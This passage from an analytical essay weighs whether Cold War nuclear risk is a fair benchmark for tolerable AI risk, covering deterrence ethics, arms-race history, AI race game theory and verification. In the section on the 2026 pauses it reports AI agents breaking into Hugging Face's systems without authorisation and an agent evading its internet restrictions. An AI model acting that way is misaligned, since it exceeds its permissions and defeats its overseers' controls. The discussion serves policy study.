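Kavka concludes that the nation would be right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to act on it. Unlike most intentions, this one matters because it makes the act unnecessary, not because it leads to it. He admits that a rational and moral person could not sincerely intend to do something they knew they would have conclusive reason not to do. He also leaves open whether real nuclear deterrence meets his conditions, since it might not do more good than harm.

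Lackey traces the dispute to two kinds of morality. Kenny wants each person to avoid being a murderer, while others want there to be as few murders as possible. Someone who holds the second view could approve of a machine that was certain to retaliate, if building it were the only way to cut the chance of an attack from 90 to 10 per cent. Lackey notes that Kenny never defends the assumption his view depends on, though Lackey does not claim to refute that view.

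Another proposal is to keep the deterrent but aim it only at military targets. Kavka worried that this might make war more likely and so endanger the civilians it was meant to spare. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that threats against an enemy's forces and leaders would now deter better than threats against cities, partly because an adversary may not believe that a democracy would kill millions of civilians. American weapons are much more accurate than they were in the early Cold War. Sagan says that half of the warheads on an early submarine missile would have landed more than a mile from their targets. Governments then were less able to spare civilians, whatever they intended.

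The philosopher Michael Walzer defended deterrence while accepting that it was wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a community may override the normal rules of war in a "supreme emergency", when it faces a danger both imminent and exceptionally terrible. He thought the threat of a Nazi victory justified Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, but not the bombing that continued once the danger had passed. He believed nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent, so governments could keep making immoral threats while they looked for a way to stop.

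The obvious objection is that a danger lasting decades is not imminent, and that an exception with no end replaces the rule. Walzer's defenders can reply that the danger would have become imminent as soon as one side gave up its deterrent. That reply holds only if *c* or *u* is high, so it depends on the same disputed probabilities as Kavka's and Lackey's arguments. The American Catholic bishops set a stricter condition. Sagan recalls that in 1983 they gave deterrence "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament. In the regulators' terms, they tolerated the risk, because they demanded further efforts to reduce it.

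### People who had threatened no one

The case for forced risk is weakest for people in countries with no part in the conflict. By Lackey's count, the five nations practising nuclear deterrence in 1985 had a third of the world's population. The other two thirds lived in countries without a nuclear deterrent, but fallout or a nuclear winter could have killed them. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Gerald Dworkin regards them as non-combatants on any view.

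Lackey borrows the legal scholar George Fletcher's principle that imposing a risk on others is fair only if they impose a similar risk in return. Drivers, for example, impose roughly similar risks on one another. Nuclear deterrence put non-nuclear countries at risk, but they could not impose a similar risk in return, and the nuclear powers were working to keep it that way through non-proliferation.

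Lackey also compares the size of the two risks. American drivers killed about 20,000 other people a year. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would be no more dangerous than driving only if it failed at most once in 10,000 years. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent a year, the expected toll abroad would be 2 million people a year, a hundred times the toll from driving. At 0.1 per cent, it would be ten times the toll from driving.

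Lackey rejects the defence that deterrence harmed nobody abroad because the war never came. His example is a dictator who offers 100 people two options. The dictator will either execute one of them, chosen by lot, or run a lottery with a 1 per cent chance that he executes them all. Each person faces the same danger either way. People who survived the second lottery would still have a complaint against the dictator for making them enter it.

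A better reply is that deterrence protected these countries too. Scouras reports that some scholars credit nuclear weapons with saving many lives by preventing large conventional wars between the major powers. Neutral countries would have suffered in those wars, and some valued American protection even without an alliance. But for a distant country that would have lost little from a Soviet conquest of Europe, *C* was close to zero, and the case for deterrence depended almost entirely on whether it made nuclear war less likely. Washington and Moscow imposed the risk of nuclear war on everyone else, even if they could regard it as forced on them.

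### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Whether the risk was forced also depends on which weapons governments built. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. On 30 October 1949 the eight members present unanimously advised against such an effort. Six of them wanted the United States never to build the bomb, because its power had no limit and it could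 become an instrument of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a test by a country that broke the pledge would be detectable.

The six argued that an American hydrogen bomb programme would not stop a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The committee recommended making more atomic bombs, and the six did not propose giving up deterrence. In effect, they thought refusing the new weapon would add very little to *c*.

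Three of the five Atomic Energy Commission members opposed the hydrogen bomb project. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, arguing that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that the weapon might deter war. Powerful members of Congress agreed. On 31 January 1950, President Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes and announced that work on the bomb would continue. He said publicly that he was responsible for ensuring the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. According to a State Department adviser's later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the others said yes, he replied that there was no choice.

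The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a less powerful weapon that used fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a fully developed hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had been studying the idea since the mid-1940s, and a group that included Andrei Sakharov was working on a design in 1948, well before Truman's decision. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and gone ahead in either case.

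This is good evidence that Truman could not have kept hydrogen bombs out of the world by unilaterally refusing to build them. Refusing would also have done little to protect Americans, since the number killed in a war would have depended mostly on Soviet weapons. But the Soviet programme does not show that America had to begin at once. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up before the Soviet Union gained a significant advantage. In the meantime, the United States could have relied on its atomic bombs. In November 1952 it tested one with a yield of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

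Nobody offered Stalin the pledge, so we cannot know whether he would have refused it. Truman's claim that he had no choice was therefore too strong. But Sakharov's testimony suggests that Stalin would probably have refused, so Truman's fear was realistic, and most of the risk from the hydrogen bomb would probably have arisen without his decision.

### A missile gap that did not exist

The pressure to build more missiles at the end of the 1950s came from a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, and some Air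 Force officers expected more. Senator John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential campaign.

Satellite photographs showed that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the number at about four. The United States had dozens of its own, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger bomber force.

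American leaders who believed the earlier estimates of Soviet missile strength thought their alternatives were worse than they were. Khrushchev shares the blame, because his secrecy and boasting were meant to make them overestimate that strength. In 1960 the risk of the new missiles still seemed unavoidable, and a government can act reasonably on bad information. That defence no longer applied once satellite photographs had shown that the estimates were too high.

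The Kennedy administration nevertheless went on to build 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The journalist David Halberstam writes in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House staff calculated that 450 Minutemen would do the same job as the 950 McNamara had requested. McNamara reportedly agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the story is accurate, he wanted the extra missiles because of domestic politics.

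He gave a more sympathetic explanation in a 1967 speech. He said that American superiority was greater than he had planned and more than the country required. In 1961 he had needed to insure against the forces the Soviet Union might build, he explained, and with better information he would have built fewer weapons. Many historians think the imbalance also encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, in which case the extra American weapons increased the danger they were supposed to reduce.

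### More warheads than retaliation needed

By the late 1960s, the Defense Department had a rough measure of how many nuclear warheads were enough. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, published the calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of the country's industry. Twice as many would kill 39 per cent but destroy almost no additional industry, because most Soviet industry was concentrated in places the first 400 would already have hit.

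To hit Soviet cities with 400 warheads in retaliation, the United States needed more than 400, because a Soviet first strike would destroy some and others would fail or miss. If only a quarter survived and only half of those reached their targets, it would have needed 3,200, about a tenth of its roughly 31,000 warheads. This comparison is crude, since many of the 31,000 were much smaller weapons for use on the battlefield or against aircraft and submarines, but those weapons weren't needed for retaliation against cities either.

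Even 400 may have been more than deterrence required. Scouras writes in *Reflections* that Kennedy held back from bombing the missile sites in Cuba during the crisis because he feared that a missile might survive and hit at least one American city, even though the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union. Scouras still considers it dangerous to assume that a small arsenal will always deter a much larger one. He says that fear of having too little to retaliate with drove the arms race, and warns that cutting arsenals might make war less destructive but more likely. Kavka also wanted deterrence to work against a future leader less cautious than those of his own day.

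In addition to these reasons for some margin of safety, American planners wanted to destroy Soviet weapons before launch and to protect allies in Europe from a larger conventional army. The second aim was closer to a necessity, because the allies feared a Soviet invasion. But NATO could have spent more on tanks and troops, and its governments preferred nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper. To that extent, Western governments chose a higher risk of nuclear war in exchange for lower military spending.

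The growth of the Soviet arsenal weakens the claim that American restraint would have ended the arms race. Between 1967 and 1980, the American total fell by roughly a quarter, while the Soviet total rose from about 8,000 warheads to about 30,000. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said in 1979 that the Soviets built whether America built or cut. But the American reduction came largely from retiring older and shorter-range weapons. Over the same years, the United States fitted its missiles with several warheads each and roughly doubled the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, so Moscow was responding to an adversary that was still competing.

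### How much of the risk was forced

Each government could reasonably feel forced to build weapons that the two could have avoided by acting together. Russell compared the Cold War to "Chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He blamed both players for taking part, but Lackey replies that states are often forced to play. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to hold firm does better to swerve. An arms race can be harder to leave, because if each side is safer with more weapons whatever the other does, both will build them, even though both would prefer that neither did. They can stop only if they reach an agreement that each can check the other is keeping.

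Complete nuclear disarmament was the hardest step to agree on. According to *Moral and Political Necessities*, the nuclear powers resisted it partly because they feared instability after abolition. One version of this fear was that the first state to rebuild the bomb could use it with impunity. Sagan questions this, because states with strong conventional forces could still retaliate. During the Cold War, however, the Soviet Union refused most inspections on its territory until the 1980s, and neither side could have been sure the other had given up its last weapons.

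The hotline and later treaties showed that limited agreements were possible, and some precautions needed no agreement. Either government could have kept fewer weapons or accepted a slower response to a warning. Both could have kept their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, which would have left more time to identify false alarms.

We can treat the forced part of the risk as the expected loss that would have remained with the safest forces that still deterred an attack. Suppose the actual forces carried a 1 per cent annual risk of a war with a loss of 100, and the safest ones would have carried a 0.6 per cent risk of a war with a loss of 60. The expected loss would have been 0.36 a year instead of 1, so a little over a third of it was forced. Nobody has measured the real figures for the safest forces, but these invented ones show how modest reductions in both the chance of war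 and the number of weapons could have removed most of the danger without giving up deterrence.

After 1949, each superpower had good reason to think it could not safely disarm alone, so both had to run some risk of nuclear war. Once Stalin's scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb, the United States had little choice about building one, though it could choose when. The United States began its missile build-up in response to a largely imaginary threat and continued after its leaders knew this. Both superpowers chose to build much of the surplus in their arsenals, whether to gain an advantage in a war, to save money on conventional forces or for political convenience at home.

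An official estimate of a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war includes both the risk that an adversary's threat forced on societies and the risk they chose to run. Their acceptance of the forced risk mainly shows how much people feared conquest. The chosen risk would be better evidence of what they tolerated for a benefit, but few voters knew how large it was.

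## Whether anyone is forced to build advanced AI

The fourth premise of the precedent argument is that advanced AI is like nuclear weapons in the respects that matter to the standard, including whether the risk is forced. People who build AI, and governments that encourage them, often say it is, because they might prefer to go slowly but somebody else won't. If they are right, the forced part of the nuclear risk is a fair comparison. Otherwise, they are running the AI risk for profit, power or better medicine, and the risks that frightened governments ran during the Cold War are a poor guide to how much AI risk is tolerable.

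### Three kinds of pressure

A government may fear that a rival state will use AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. A country that chose not to build advanced AI could end up much worse off, but only if the rival built the system, kept control of it, gained an overwhelming advantage from it, and used that advantage before anyone could respond.

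A company faces a different threat. If it holds back while a competitor releases a better product, it loses customers, investors and staff. That pressure is real, but the company's government can relieve it by imposing the same rules on every company. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between countries. A country that lets its own companies race each other is therefore choosing the risk, unless foreign competition makes regulation too dangerous.

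The third pressure is the fear that a less careful developer will build advanced AI first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls acting on this fear "benevolent preemption". Tan's examples are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have all justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that others would do it worse. If someone else is certain to build the system, and less safely, a careful developer who refrains leaves everyone worse off. But every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, and they cannot all be right. Each new company founded on this belief also gives the others another competitor to worry about.

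### The case that the race is real

American officials openly describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

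*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that company leaders Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also cited the race with China in arguing against restrictions on its use of copyrighted material. Companies profit from light regulation, so their warnings are weak evidence of how serious the foreign threat is.

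*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reasons, independent of anyone's sincerity, why states may be forced to build advanced AI. No authority stands above states, so each has to guard its own power. Safety researchers would like governments to halt a project when its AI shows a dangerous ability such as hacking, but armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check on one another, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

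They also describe how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose a company develops an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year. A country that was six months behind at the start could soon be years behind. The United States could arguably have waited for the Soviets to test a hydrogen bomb and then caught up, but catching up might be impossible with AI that improves itself.

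A country with a secure nuclear deterrent has strong protection against conquest, however advanced its rival's AI is. Not building advanced AI would endanger its survival only if a rival's AI could overcome that deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a reliable missile defence possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even ones directed by a superintelligence. Nobody can test either view yet, so the military pressure to build AI remains more speculative than the pressure that followed the Soviet bomb test of 1949.

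*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that governments feel compelled to compete but argues that an all-out attempt to win would be disastrous. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI improve itself at full speed would probably end in a loss of control, and that China would not sit idle while the United States tried to build superintelligence.

### The case that racing is a mistake

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the argument for racing to build AGI rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, it matters greatly who that owner is, and other countries are racing or likely to. They argue that racing would be a mistake even if all four were true, and they also dispute the second and fourth.

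It is doubtful that a country could dominate its rivals just by being ahead in AI. If AI systems improved through numbered levels, a country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15, but not necessarily one with level 29. The winner would need a long lead, which is hard to keep when spies can steal a trained model and rivals can sabotage a data centre. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems might produce such a lead, but would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result.

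Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before more advanced ones replace them. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research, so going slowly would help them little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that technical research addresses only part of the danger. A perfectly obedient AI could still serve a dictator, or provoke a rival into a preventive war. Laws and treaties against those outcomes take time to negotiate, and better AI speeds that up only a little.

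Another argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment without losing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would let the United States get that far without attacking, and that Washington would then use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so. A country that feared losing its lead would also have a reason never to slow down.

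On the fourth assumption, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was racing towards superintelligence. They added that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be strange in a race for national survival. The two assessments are not independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the later paper with Rendall. Public statements and budgets also reveal little about any secret programme.

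The missile gap of 1960 was imaginary, and satellite photographs showed this within about a year because missiles are large and easy to count. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI can't be counted this way, and that tests of what a system can do are often very inaccurate. A false belief that China was about to win the AI race could therefore last much longer, and American efforts to catch up could persuade China to start racing.

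Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. This is a large gap in their case, because that certainty is what would force the country to take the risk. They reply that no government is certain to race, and that each government's actions affect what the others do.

### Arms-race talk and safety limits

Khlaaf and Myers West object for a different reason. They regard the danger from superintelligence as speculative, and worry that companies and officials use a supposed race with China to justify putting today's AI into weapons and critical infrastructure without the tests that other equipment has to pass.

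Khlaaf and Myers West offer the risk analyst Chauncey Starr as a counterexample. He believed Truman was right to use the atomic bomb, and he worked on risk during a real arms race. He still held that in a democracy engineers should only measure risk, and society's representatives should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now do both.

They illustrate this with the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In older industries, the developer has to show that the system meets a limit derived from a risk analysis. They complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set that limit, so the company chooses the standard it has to meet. They also quote Vice-President Vance's remark that the AI future will not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

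Rushing to adopt AI could even weaken a country. Commercial AI models give attackers new ways into military systems, such as tampering with their training data. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right about this, an army that declined to adopt unreliable AI would be no worse off against China and might be better off. The pressure to hurry would then come from a mistake about what makes an army strong.

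Their argument is more convincing for present military uses than for the much more capable systems that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Their claim that AI had no definable record of success in war was easier to defend in 2025, when they made it, than it is now. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that AI can attack effectively. But nobody had authorised the break-in, which supports the complaint that these systems are too unreliable for military use.

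Khlaaf and Myers West also insist that AI is a means of supporting decisions and automating work, and "is not itself a weapon". This matters to the fourth premise because a nuclear warhead has almost no use except to threaten or destroy, while people hope that AI will cure diseases and make them richer. To the extent that developers build AI for those benefits, they are choosing to take the risk.

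### How an unsafe AI system differs from a deterrent

A government that feels threatened may want to answer a rival's AI with its own, as it would answer a rival's missiles. The comparison fails in four steps:

1. A nuclear deterrent protects its owner while it sits unused. Accidents can happen, as at Goldsboro, but nobody has to fire the weapon to benefit from it.
2. An AI system gives its owner an advantage only when it is running, whether it designs weapons, breaks into networks or does research.
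3. If the owner cannot control the system, the harm reaches the owner as well as the rival, and no enemy has to decide to attack.
4. One side's missiles can deter the other side from firing. A second unsafe AI does nothing to make the first one safe, and it gives disaster another chance to happen.

Building advanced AI protects the builder only if a rival's system would have worked and the rival would have used it for domination. It does not protect against the rival losing control of its system, unless the builder finishes first and the rival then stops. Even then, the builder has only replaced that risk with the risk of losing control of its own system.

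### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

Tan's model shows how two rational governments could nevertheless race towards a disaster that both of them fear. Each can deploy AGI first or be second. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the winner gains a prize worth *V* and the loser gains nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*. The expected results are:

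First: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels when a government compares them, so going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose two governments could each deploy an AI system that is 80 per cent likely to be safe. The first to deploy loses 10 by doing so and gains 30 if the system is safe, while a catastrophe is a loss of 100 for each side. Going first has an expected value of −6 (24 − 20 − 10) and being second has one of −20. Both governments therefore want to go first, although each would be better off at zero if neither deployed. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead, the values fall to −186 and −200, and going first is still better than being second.

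With these numbers, a government prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government that does not strike first survives as long as its ability to retaliate deters the other side, so waiting is worth about zero. Only striking risks catastrophe, so that risk does not cancel out when the two choices are compared. If π now stands for the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be fired, and the other numbers stay the same, victory has to be worth more than 37.5 to justify a first strike. If war would cost 1,000, victory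 has to be worth more than 262.5, so more destructive weapons give a government a stronger reason to wait.

Much of this contrast comes from Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival holds back if you wait, while an AI rival goes ahead. A president in 1962 who was certain that Soviet missiles were about to launch would also have had little to gain from waiting. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the AI race has already begun. He cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which each side can choose whether to race. The study finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

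A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if you hold back, and suppose that if it doesn't, nobody does. Holding back is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and going first is better only if:

π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term cancels out only when *q* is 1. Tan's formula also omits any loss from being dominated, though he describes the loser as giving up its sovereignty. The table adds such a loss and gives the value of *q* above which going first is better.

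| Loss from domination by the rival | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 93% |
| 50 | 10% | 78% |

A government that fears domination and expects a moderate catastrophe will race to build advanced AI even if it only slightly suspects that its rival will. If it expects a catastrophe ten times worse, it should hold back unless it is fairly sure that its rival will go ahead. Tan has therefore shown what follows if a rival is certain to go ahead, but has not shown that any rival is certain to do so.

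Fear of a less careful rival adds to the pressure to build first. If you think your own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and your rival's only 70 per cent, going first also reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, that reduction adds 100 to the value of going first. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest reason to hurry.

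Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make the leader post a bond, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. To make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for both sides together, the bond would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller bond would still encourage caution. The second is for the two sides to agree in advance to share the prize. With the original numbers, the loser would need a 40 per cent share for the leader to wait that long.

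### What verification changes

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back, and both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to race to build advanced AI. A's payoff is 3 if both hold back, 2 if only A races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only B races. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner might lose control of its system. A should hold back if it is sure that B will, and race if it is sure that B will race. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, holding back gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. Two countries that both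 want restraint can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

Supporters of racing would say that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, perhaps 4. A should then race whatever B does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this payoff to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse for A than holding back, and it is better if B races, so even a slight chance that B will race favours racing. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but their case would be stronger if the risk of losing control made racing alone worse than mutual restraint, as in the table above.

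Suppose inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a country that races in secret, early enough for the other to join in. If they do, both countries get 1. Holding back then gives A an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*, and racing gives it 1 + *p*(1 − *v*), so holding back is better if *p* is above (1 − *v*)/2. The same method works for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 2 | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 4 |
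|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 13% |

Good inspection makes restraint sensible even between countries that barely trust each other and would each like to win alone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to inspect AI development. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which governments could track through licensing and monitor with tamper-evident cameras. Satellites can spot undeclared data centres. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival complied, without revealing secrets.

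These methods may not work for long. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspection could also fail near the end of a race. Tan describes a "breakout", in which a country learns that its rival has almost finished and rushes out its own unsafe system. In the example, *v* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, and it falls as the time needed to finish gets shorter.

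Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at dominance, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. A country able to do this would not have to choose between racing and submitting. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over apparently harmless computing, unless it expected that state to gain a decisive advantage. If the threat worked, it would reduce the pressure to build unsafe AI but add some risk of nuclear war.

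Rival countries can share what they learn about AI safety without inspections or threats. Each has a reason to do so, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The pauses of 2026

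Several companies slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

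On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

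These decisions show that a leading company can stop for weeks while its competitors continue. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. The decisions also count against Tan's prediction that an accident short of extinction would slow the race only if it changed the rewards. OpenAI slowed down after two such accidents, although the rewards for winning were as large as before.

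But pausing for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the technology, and OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model six days after it restarted the large training run. Both companies also had their own reasons to fix systems that were breaking into other people's computers, including the threat of lawsuits and regulation. The pauses don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead for good. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

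In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei seems to prefer mutual restraint but to be reluctant to go first. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Such promises are easy to make, but they count against the claim that no competitor would ever hold back.

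The American government could relieve the competitive pressure between American companies by binding them all to the same rules, but so far it has declined to. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) quotes the president saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. As long as this remains the policy, the government has chosen to allow the risk from competition between American companies, unless it can show that common rules would give China a dangerous lead.

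Whether the United States would hold back from building advanced AI depends partly on whether China would too, and the two governments have only begun to find out. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Talks may make each side think the other is more likely to hold back, but neither measure includes inspections. Until one government has proposed inspections and the other has refused them, neither can show that its rival has forced it to build advanced AI.

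## Using nuclear war risk as a number for AI

Even if we accept every premise of the precedent argument, we have to convert both the period and the number of deaths before using Cold War risk as a limit for AI. The obvious figure to start from is 1 per cent a year, which lies within the range of American official estimates from around 1970. This is the annual probability of a war that many people would have survived, while estimates of AI risk often refer to a single event that kills everyone.

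### A yearly risk and a single gamble

Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-off 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. An annual risk of 1 per cent adds up to the same probability after *n* years, where 1 − 0.99^*n* = 0.1:

*n* = ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 10.5

On this measure, the gamble is as dangerous as ten and a half years of the Cold War. This figure depends heavily on the annual probability of nuclear war, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

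| One-off AI risk | Equivalent at 0.1% a year | Equivalent at 1% a year | Equivalent at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10% | 105 years | 10.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 693 years | 69 years | 23 years |

People who live with a yearly risk can respond to a scare, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up the hotline, whereas a single gamble with the same cumulative probability gives them no chance to do so. If the annual risk is 1 per cent for ten years and a near miss then leads governments to halve it, the cumulative probability over 45 years is 24 per cent instead of 36.

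However, AI risk may be spread over many years rather than taken in a single gamble. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI catastrophe could happen at several stages, including long after the first AGI. A 10 per cent risk at the start, followed by 1 per cent a year for twenty years, would give a cumulative risk of about 26 per cent.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, expect much of the risk from AI to come from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Companies would then have to share any annual limit. If five companies each made two such decisions a year, and each decision carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the annual risk would be 9.6 per cent. Keeping the total near 1 per cent would mean limiting the risk from each decision to 0.1 per cent. American regulators faced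 a similar problem with rocket launches. They used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

### Counting the deaths

A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people today. If the annual probability of such a war is 1 per cent, the expected toll is 8 million deaths a year. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so an annual probability of 0.1 per cent gives the same expected toll. The table shows the annual chance of extinction that would give the same expected deaths as nuclear war under other assumptions.

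| Share of humanity killed by a nuclear war | War at 0.1% a year | War at 1% a year | War at 3% a year |
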